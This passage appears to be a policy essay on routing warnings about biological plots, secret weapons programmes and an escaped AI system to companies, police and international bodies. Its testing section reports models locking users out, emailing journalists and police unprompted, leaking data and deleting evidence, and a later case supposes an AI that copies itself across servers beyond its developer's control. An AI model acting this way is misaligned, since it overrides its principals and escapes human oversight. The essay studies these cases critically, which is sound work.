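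Van Dort proposes a compulsory system modelled on the one for child abuse images. American providers that find such images must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards the reports to police at home and abroad. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. In Van Dort's version, companies would report serious threats to a similar tipline, and independent experts would decide whether to tell the police. Companies would no longer have to make the hardest decisions themselves or know whom to call in country A.

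The comparison is limited because images of child abuse are illegal in themselves and software can match many of them to known copies, whereas a conversation about guns or viruses is usually lawful and someone has to interpret it. A tipline for threats could also overwhelm its experts if companies reported every doubtful case to avoid a fine. The child protection centre received more than 20 million reports in 2024.

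### When the threat is biological

OpenAI said in June 2025 that it could suspend accounts for biological misuse and might notify the police in egregious cases. Anthropic also prohibits such misuse, and its privacy policy lets it disclose a user's data if it judges this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Under both policies, the company decides which cases are serious enough to report and which country's authorities to tell.

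That second choice can be awkward. OpenAI's policy (2026) is to accept government requests for user data only if they are legal demands consistent with international human rights norms or concern emergencies in which someone could die or be seriously hurt. A company that volunteers a warning has to make a similar judgement about the police who will receive it. The foreign military laboratory that Anthropic cut off in 2026 is an even harder case. If Anthropic told the laboratory's own government, the report might reach the people who ordered the work, and telling a rival government would mean making an accusation that Anthropic could not prove.

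The usual threshold, that a threat be "imminent", also fits biological plots badly. It makes sense for a shooting, which a person can carry out on the day they decide to. But the man in A may need months to grow and test his pathogen, and during that time he could be extremely dangerous without being an imminent threat. A warning would help most during those months, because A's police would have time to check it. A better test for biological cases would give more weight to how many people could die and less to how soon.

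Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with this kind of problem for longer. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London by a supplier that had not realised what it was. Leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on common checks. Its members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If an order raises concern, a specialist asks what it is for and whether the customer's institution has approved the work. The company can then refuse the order and inform the authorities.

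US government guidance from 2023 advises suppliers to call the FBI's weapons of mass destruction coordinator in their area. OpenAI's published policy is less specific and refers only to law enforcement. The US guidance is voluntary, but in 2024 the government decided to limit federally funded researchers to suppliers that screen orders and report suspicious ones. President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy in May 2025. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

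No international office receives reports of suspicious orders. An American supplier that knows nobody in the customer's country can still tell the FBI, which has staff in about 60 embassies and can approach the local police. A supplier elsewhere would have to rely on its own police and their channels abroad. If nobody follows up, the customer loses only that order and can try another company, and no general rule requires the first supplier to warn its competitors.

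Screening also misses a great deal. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Still, DNA companies know the customer's delivery address and can hold back the product while they ask questions, whereas an AI company may have only an email address and a conversation.

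### Developers' rules for models that want to report

In all these cases a person decides whether to warn the authorities. A model with access to email could send a warning on its own, which researchers call AI whistleblowing. The leading developers currently tell their models not to do this.

Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The January 2026 version says it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it has exhausted other options. For now, however, Anthropic wants Claude to "basically rule out" doing so, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has made no arrangements for such reports. Claude may object, refuse to take part, or use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has opened to it.

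OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, has been stricter. The 2025 version told models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document and based it on faithfulness to human intent. That principle gives a model little scope to contact the police on its own initiative.

### Tests of what models do

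In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave the model staged evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a command line, and instructions to act boldly according to its values. Claude often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of their systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one published example, it wrote to American regulators about a drug company that seemed to be falsifying trial data. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes Anthropic's warning that such interventions could misfire if users gave the model "incomplete or misleading information".

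Claude's choice of recipients was also poor for some purposes. Journalists may be good people to tell about a fraud, but if a model told journalists and the police about the man in A at the same time, he could read about the investigation before the police arrived.

Other companies' models also depart from their instructions. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* tested open-source models on 128 scenarios in 16 fields. The models processed confidential documents for organisations in regulated industries. Some documents raised concerns about public welfare that conflicted with the models' instructions, such as an instruction to log problems internally. The models overrode their instructions in up to 47.7% of cases. That figure is a maximum and includes leaking data and tampering with evidence as well as whistleblowing, so it does not measure how often a model would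 send a useful warning.

Models can also err by doing too little. In the scenario of *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive uses violence to stop an employee from reporting fraud to the federal authorities, then tells an AI agent to delete the messages that reveal this. The best response was to use the available tools to call for help. Some agents refused to delete the messages, but others recognised them as evidence of a crime and deleted them anyway.

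The same model may even behave differently from one attempt to the next. *Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which a model was asked to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar. While working, the model found a legal review showing that the company's main client used the company's product to watch and target the population. Sometimes the model added its concerns to the email to investors. Other times it refused the task, or improved the email without raising any concerns.

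*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) uses a design closer to the case of the engineer in country A. In each of ten imaginary companies, an expert has warned in writing that a plan is unlawful or unsafe, and management has overruled the expert. The agent has to sign off the plan and send a message that conceals the danger from the people it affects. A judge records separately whether the agent approves the plan, hides the danger, reveals it or objects to management. Recording these separately matters because an agent can object to its managers without telling any outsider, which is roughly what Anthropic's constitution asks for.

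All of these tests use invented crimes, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently in a real company. The results are still a strong argument against relying on today's models to report on their own initiative, because nobody could predict which threats they would report, to whom, or whether they would help hide one.

### Should models be able to warn outsiders?

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for allowing AI systems to report wrongdoing. AI systems that work inside a company can read its files and internal messages, so they may see evidence that no regulator or foreign government can reach. An AI agent at the engineer's company might notice that managers had hidden a dangerous test result, even if she had not. The essay acknowledges that AI whistleblowing today is an unintended side effect of training, but argues that developers could train models to investigate further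 and to match their reports to the strength of the evidence. A model also has no career to risk by reporting, unlike the engineer.

The most obvious objection to letting a model report users directly to the police is false alarms, because real plotters are so rare. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 would flag about 50,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 500 would be genuine. These numbers are invented, but any search for very rare offenders has the same problem. The police would receive all 50,000 false alarms if the model wrote to them itself, whereas human reviewers can remove most of them first.

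Human reviewers make mistakes too. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his infant son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google, which has people check flagged images, reported the pictures as child abuse. The police investigated and found he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore his account. A mistaken report about a biological weapon could bring armed officers to a student's home.

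Privacy is an objection to reporting by both models and companies. Geist sees little difference between monitoring chatbot conversations and asking Google to monitor and report on people's emails. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what these conversations contain, including those of people with mental health problems. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill could affect. The danger is greater in countries that jail government critics, because a duty to report threats to the local police could become a duty to inform on dissidents.

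Planted evidence is a worse problem for a model than for a company. Someone who wanted to harm a rival laboratory could give a model forged emails and lab notes so that it would report the laboratory. A human investigator could telephone the laboratory or compare the documents with other records, but a model may have only the files it was given. Safety researchers also routinely show models fake crimes, as they did in every test above. If models with real email access reported these, police would waste time on crimes that never happened.

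These objections are strong against a model that picks its own recipients and writes to them without permission, but weaker against one that can pass a concern to a trained team, along with the evidence and an honest account of what is uncertain. Anthropic's constitution already allows this where someone with authority has set up the channel, and OpenAI uses a similar process for its customers, in which software flags go to human reviewers. The arrangement fails if the developer is hiding the danger, because the team works for the developer. Reports would then have to go to someone outside the company who had agreed in advance to receive them and could check them.

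## Choosing where to send a warning: three worked cases

A private sender (a person, a company, or an AI system with permission to report) can reach some institutions directly and others only through a government. Where no rule sets a time limit, the table's last column gives the nearest precedent or an estimate.

| Recipient | Can a private sender reach it? | Must it respond? | What can it do itself? | Usual delay |
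|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's developer or operator | Yes | Usually not, though some laws require incident reports | Check the evidence, suspend accounts, switch off its own systems, tell the police | Software flags at once; human review has no published time |
| Police in the sender's country | Yes | Depends on national law | Search and arrest at home, contact foreign police | Same day if they consider it urgent |
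| Territorial state | Yes, through its police or an embassy | It owes other states a duty to prevent biological attacks, but owes the sender nothing | Search, seize, arrest, shut down | Same day if willing; no limit if not |
| Threatened state | Yes, in the same way | No duty to the sender | Protect its own people, press other states to act | Hours at home; abroad it depends on others |
| INTERPOL | Only by writing to it | No | Alert the police of 196 countries | A notice goes out on the day of approval, but approval has no deadline |
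| WHO | Yes | It must assess the reports it takes up | Question the state, warn other states, declare an emergency | 24 hours for the state's first reply |
| UN Secretary-General | By letter, but only a state can request an investigation | Not to a private sender | Alert the Security Council, investigate an attack that has happened | In Syria, from 26 days to almost nine months |
| Security Council | No | It must meet if a UN member asks | Order sanctions, authorise force | Same day over Kuwait in 1990; never if a veto stops it |
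| IAEA (nuclear only) | By letter | No | Inspect nuclear sites, report a state to the Council | 454 days from finding to referral over Iran |

The companies and national authorities in the first four rows can stop something themselves, at least on their own premises or territory. The international bodies can only alert, investigate or give orders that others carry out.

International bodies are also harder to reach. INTERPOL's *If you need help* tells the public to contact local police, even about an international crime that someone is still planning. INTERPOL's National Central Bureaus do not respond to the public either, although most of them can get police in their own countries to act, according to INTERPOL's *National Central Bureaus (NCBs)*. WHO is the most open of these bodies. Its *International Health Regulations (2005)* allow it to consider a report from any source. If a government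 turns down WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the recent amendments state that WHO "should" share its information with other countries, whereas the previous wording was "may".

An AI system's warning nearly always goes first to its developer, because the leading developers tell their models not to contact outsiders on their own initiative. The cases below are therefore mostly about what the developer's staff should do next.

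### A small group spread over several countries

Suppose the man in country A has two helpers and no government support. He has ordered synthetic DNA from a company in B, keeps his plans on servers in C and intends to attack D. An AI developer's software has flagged his questions. A can arrest him, B can stop the order and C can secure the servers, each under its own law and without asking the others.

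The best recipient then depends on what the group cannot do without. If it is waiting for an item that few companies sell, the seller may stop the plot faster than any police force could, because a company needs no warrant to withhold its goods. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* considers synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, since suppliers can stop a dangerous order before it ships. Holding an order by mistake also does little harm, since an honest researcher loses only a few days. A shipowner can also stop a delivery, as when the owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert it before it reached Libya with centrifuge parts.

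This advantage disappears if the group can buy the same thing elsewhere next week. Similarly, C's police could cripple the plot by seizing a server that runs software the group cannot replace, but if the server only holds notes that the man has copied, C is mainly useful for evidence.

A sender also cannot assume that a supplier will tell the police. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) found that the United States had no codified mechanism for suppliers to alert officials. NTI noted in an earlier proposal for shared screening that many countries had no suitable authority for suppliers to report to. A sender who warns a supplier should therefore warn the police too.

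A sensible order would be:

1. **The developer's response team, at once.** It can compare the flagged questions with the rest of the account and preserve the records.
2. **Police in the developer's country, the same day.** They can vouch for the warning and may have officers in the embassies of A and B.
3. **The supplier in B, through B's police if there is time.** A delayed delivery looks more ordinary than a refusal, so it is less likely to alarm the man.
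4. **A's police, within hours.** Only they can arrest him and search his rooms.
5. **C's round-the-clock contact point for cybercrime.** It can have the files preserved while prosecutors prepare a formal request.
6. **D's government.** It can prepare hospitals and watch its borders.

If the man already has the pathogen, A's police should move up to second place, alongside the developer's own police, because stopping another delivery would no longer prevent an attack. D should get the warning at the same time. INTERPOL becomes useful if he flees, and WHO if someone falls ill or dangerous samples go missing. The Security Council would add nothing while A, B and C are all willing to act.

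The first step is the weak point, because if the developer's staff decide the case is not serious enough, nobody else hears of it, as happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A second reviewer with authority to overrule the first would reduce this risk.

### A suspected secret state weapons programme

Suppose the flagged questions come from a military laboratory in A and suggest work on a weapon, but could also fit a vaccine project. A's police answer to the government that runs the laboratory. INTERPOL would probably stay out, WHO would have to consult A's government first, and the UN Secretary-General's investigators could start only after an attack.

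That leaves the complaint procedures of the Biological Weapons Convention. A might agree to let visitors in, which would be a diplomatic success. If it refused, only the Security Council could order it to open the laboratory, and a permanent member could veto the order. Even a nuclear case would end up at the Council, because the IAEA would have to refer A there.

Other governments could still restrict trade with A, but this would not get an inspector through the door.

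Since nobody can make a quick arrest, the sender should look for recipients who can check the claim. The developer's lawyers and security staff should keep the evidence within a small group and send it to officials in their own government who work on biological weapons. Those officials can compare it with satellite photographs, purchasing records and other intelligence. If the claim appears sound, they should share the evidence with a few other governments, including at least one that has no quarrel with A. They should then approach the countries that supply the laboratory, which can lawfully hold back exports without proving anything. Questioning A will reveal that someone has noticed, so a government should do that only after these steps, and make a formal complaint last.

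D's place in this order is the hardest to decide. D has the most to lose if nobody warns it, but it also has the strongest reason to believe a doubtful accusation and attack. One compromise is to tell D early which kind of disease to prepare for, without saying where the laboratory is. D could then stock medicines and train its doctors. It would certainly ask for more, and if the evidence pointed to an attack within days, the sender's government should give D everything it needed to protect itself.

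Taking several weeks to check a warning is easier to justify here than in the small-group case, because a state programme usually lasts for years. If the suspicion is correct, A can use the delay to produce more of the agent. But an early public accusation would let A clean the laboratory before anyone preserves the evidence, and a false accusation could discredit later ones.

This order fails if the developer is in A. A's government can forbid the company to speak and may punish staff who do. If A has independent courts or a strong legislature, staff might take the evidence to them. Otherwise they would have to contact a foreign government at considerable personal risk, and none of the institutions in the table could protect them.

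### An AI system out of control on servers in several countries

Suppose an AI system has copied itself onto rented servers in countries A, B and C, and its developer can no longer direct it. B and C want to shut it down. A refuses, either because it doubts the danger or because it hopes to use the system.

One surviving copy of the AI system may be enough for it to start again, whereas stopping one indispensable part may end the small group's plot. Criminals revived Emotet within ten months of the police operation against it, and a capable AI system might need much less time. The people who control the servers therefore need to act together, and the first of them to shut one down may alert the system.

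Companies are again the quickest place to start. A company that rents out servers can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. It can also do this in every country where it controls the machines. A workable order would be:

1. **The developer and the companies that own the servers.** The developer can cancel the system's passwords and help others recognise its copies. If managers are hiding the problem, staff should go straight to a regulator or a national AI institute.
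2. **Authorities in B and C, together.** The cybercrime contact points can pass on the request within hours, and AI institutes can advise on whether a shutdown has worked.
3. **A's government, with the technical evidence and an offer of help.** If its refusal comes from doubt, evidence may change its mind. If it wants to use the system, others should tell it as little as possible about their plans.
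4. **Companies outside A on which the copy in A depends.** They may be able to cut off its accounts, payments or network connections.
5. **The Security Council, if isolating A's servers fails.** This step is useless if A is a permanent member or has one as a protector.

Hospitals, banks and power companies should get a warning as soon as they face a specific danger, whatever stage the others have reached. If the system is already doing serious harm, B and C should shut down the copies they can reach without waiting for A. This may leave a copy running, but it reduces the computing power available to the system.

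The sender also has to consider how to send the message. If the system can read its developer's email, it will also see a warning sent to the developer by email. Telephone calls or meetings between people who know each other would be safer, and knowing each other is particularly important if the system can imitate a voice.

The developer's home government could also order the developer to cut off any access it still controls, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. But that would not delete a copy on someone else's server in A.

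At least one standing arrangement between police and private companies might help. Since 2019, vetted companies have been able to share intelligence about cyberattacks with INTERPOL through its Project Gateway. INTERPOL's *Spotlight Cybercrime Outreach* reports eleven partners, including security firms, technology providers and financial institutions. A developer in the scheme could report the system's attacks on other computers, but INTERPOL would still need national police to act on them.

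### The American duty to warn

In all three cases, one government may have to warn another, perhaps an enemy. The United States has a "duty to warn" policy for this. Newsday (2024) reports that American officials put more emphasis on sharing such warnings after al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed mostly Kenyans.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, turned the practice into a written directive on 21 July 2015. The directive, *Duty to Warn*, applies when an agency has "credible and specific information" about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The agency must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The victim does not have to be American, and the target can be a building or other place.

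One senior officer confirms that the information is good enough to act on, and a different one decides whether to waive the duty to warn. An agency may stay silent if, for example, the intended victim already knows of the threat, is a terrorist, or cannot be warned without unduly endangering American sources. When officials are unsure whether a threat meets the threshold, they should warn unless one of the grounds for silence applies. They can remove everything that would reveal a source, and can deliver the message anonymously if nothing else would protect the source. In an emergency, an agency can send a warning before consulting the others. Nobody can sue the government for failing to warn them.

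On 3 January 2024 two suicide bombers attacked a memorial ceremony in Kerman, Iran, for General Qassem Soleimani, whom the United States had killed in a drone strike four years earlier. The Islamic State group claimed the attack, which killed 95 people. The United States had privately warned Iran beforehand. ClickOrlando's *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* (2024) notes that the two countries had no diplomatic relations, and that the American official who confirmed the warning did not explain how it reached Iran.

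American officials said the warning was specific about the location. It came more than a week before the bombing, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Denies Report Of U.S. Tip-Off Ahead of Deadly Islamic State Attack*. Iran's state news agency quoted a diplomatic source who denied that any warning had arrived, and a security source who said the Americans would have sent any warning only to protect themselves from Iran's response. Iran may still have made some use of the information. Iran Times (2024) reports Iran's account that the bombers could not get near Soleimani's tomb because security there was too tight.

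Two months later the United States warned Russia. The Washington Post reported that on 6 March American officials shared intelligence about Islamic State plans with Russia and named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, as a possible target. On 7 March the US Embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts, for 48 hours. The same day, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had prevented an attack on a Moscow synagogue, which the American information had also mentioned, according to one official. A teenager who worked in the hall's coat check later said that staff had received instructions on what to do in an attack and that security checks had become stricter.

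Nothing happened at the hall during those 48 hours. On 19 March President Vladimir Putin called the Western warnings "outright blackmail". On 22 March gunmen entered the hall, killed more than 140 people and set it on fire. The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, Sergei Naryshkin, said afterwards that the American information had been "too general". Some American officials thought the Russians might have relaxed when no attack came in the first few days. MCAC's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* describes the warning as right about the venue but imprecise about the timing.

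These episodes are good evidence that a warning can get through even between very hostile countries, but much weaker evidence of how often warnings prevent attacks. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous American officials, who had an interest in showing that they had given fair warning. Attacks prevented by a tip also get less attention than attacks that happen. Putin thanked the United States for information that helped stop attacks in St Petersburg in 2017 and 2019, when relations were already poor. The United States has mishandled warnings too. In 2011 the FSB told American officials that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived in the United States, followed extremist groups. The officials concluded that he was no threat there, and in 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon.

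Moscow and Kerman also differ from the case of the man in A because Russia and Iran were each both the territorial state and the target. The government that received the warning therefore had police on the spot and its own citizens to save. The American duty to warn is owed to intended victims and their protectors. If an American agency learned of the man's plot, the directive would lead it to warn D, but would not by itself require it to warn A, the only one of the two that can arrest him.

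The policy covers the other two cases poorly. A secret laboratory may not pose an "impending" threat to anyone in particular. The directive defines killing as a deliberate act against a specific person or group, so an AI system that endangered people by accident might not meet the definition. American officials could still choose to warn others in both cases. The directive applies only to intelligence agencies, so an AI company has no duty under it. But a company could copy the rule that the person who confirms a threat can't also be the one who decides to stay silent about it.

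A sender who warns of a 48-hour danger should say whether the danger ends then or whether they know nothing about the following days. They should ask for an acknowledgement and write again when the 48 hours run out. Repeating a warning takes little effort, and in the Moscow case it might have kept the stricter checks at the concert hall in place.

### The costs of telling many people

When a sender is unsure whom to trust, adding a few recipients usually helps, because any one of them may ignore the warning. Beyond those few, the risk of a leak grows faster than the chance that someone will act.

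Suppose each recipient has an even chance of acting and a one in twenty chance of leaking. With three recipients, there is an 88% chance that at least one acts and a 14% chance that at least one leaks. With 20 recipients, action is almost certain, but the chance of a leak rises to 64%. The starting chances are invented, and the calculation assumes that each recipient decides independently. In practice, several governments may all reject a warning because they distrust the sender, which makes a long list even less useful. A recipient with no power to act, such as a distant police force, only adds to the risk of a leak.

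How much a leak matters depends on the threat. The man in case A might flee, destroy his samples or release the pathogen early. A state laboratory might move its equipment and produce convincing paperwork for a vaccine project. If an AI system has escaped control, the warning may have to be kept from the system itself. Once someone has released a pathogen, secrecy matters much less, and there is a strong case for telling every health ministry.

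A warning can also give a government a pretext for force. The false story about Iraq's mobile germ factories helped build support for a war, and Israel used the IAEA Board's finding against Iran to justify its strikes in 2025. No wording can prevent this, but a sender can make misuse harder by separating what it saw from what it suspects and listing innocent explanations. It should also tell each recipient who else has the warning, so that nobody mistakes copies of one message for independent confirmation.

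The sender may also come under suspicion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) argues that the Kremlin treated the American warning as "proof" of American involvement. Iran accused the United States and Israel of involvement in the Kerman bombing. A foreign company that reports a plot could face similar accusations, and its local employees might suffer for it.

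The third drawback is that a warning can spread dangerous information. A police officer searching the man's room needs the address, a description of the man and advice on protective clothing, but not his laboratory method. Only a few specialists need the method, to judge whether the plan would work. The sender should therefore write two versions, one with the method and one without, as American intelligence agencies do when they prepare a version of a warning that omits its sources.

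### What a trusted intermediary could do

A trusted intermediary would be an organisation that receives a warning in confidence, has specialists check it, removes dangerous details and passes it to the people who can act. It would need staff at all hours and known contacts in many countries.

Such an organisation would help most with dangerous information, because the full evidence could stay with a few specialists. It would also make leaks less likely, because it could keep the list of recipients short and tell them in a sensible order, but some risk would remain because somebody in A or B must eventually learn enough to act. It could either reduce or increase the danger of a pretext for war. A careful assessment might expose a false story before a government adopted it, but a mistaken assessment from a respected organisation would be more persuasive than an anonymous tip.

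No existing organisation appears to do this for tips about suspected plotters or state weapons programmes, though some do similar work in narrower fields. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software at DNA companies missed them. They worked in confidence with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and officials, and published their findings in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted improved software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that a nonprofit called IBBIS now holds the sensitive data. Researchers must give IBBIS their identity, employer and purpose, and an expert committee decides whether they may see the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to sustain the arrangement.

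The SBRC, a consortium founded in 2024, coordinates responses to flaws in the same kind of screening software. It has already dealt with findings from Microsoft and another research team. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, 2026) reports that the consortium has data-sharing agreements and is still setting up a permanent working group.

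Both organisations borrow from computer security, where researchers routinely report software flaws privately and give the maker time to repair them. In July 2026 American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published guidance for software suppliers on running a programme for such reports (CISA, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, 2026). Unlike a software company, which normally wants to repair its product, the territorial state may want to protect the suspect, and an intermediary would have no more power over that state than the sender had.

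An intermediary would also need an office in some country. If that were the United States, American courts could demand its records, and China might reasonably doubt that the intermediary would handle a warning about an American laboratory fairly. Offices in several countries could check one another, but each would add people who might leak information. Spies would also try to join the staff or read the files.

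A single intermediary could also make the same mistake as a company's reviewers and decide that a real threat was not worth reporting. Senders should therefore remain free to go directly to the police, and the intermediary should have to answer within a fixed time, perhaps a few hours for an urgent case. An intermediary would be most useful for a suspected state programme, where there is usually time to check and the wrong recipient can do great harm. If a man is about to leave his house with a pathogen, the sender should call the police in A.
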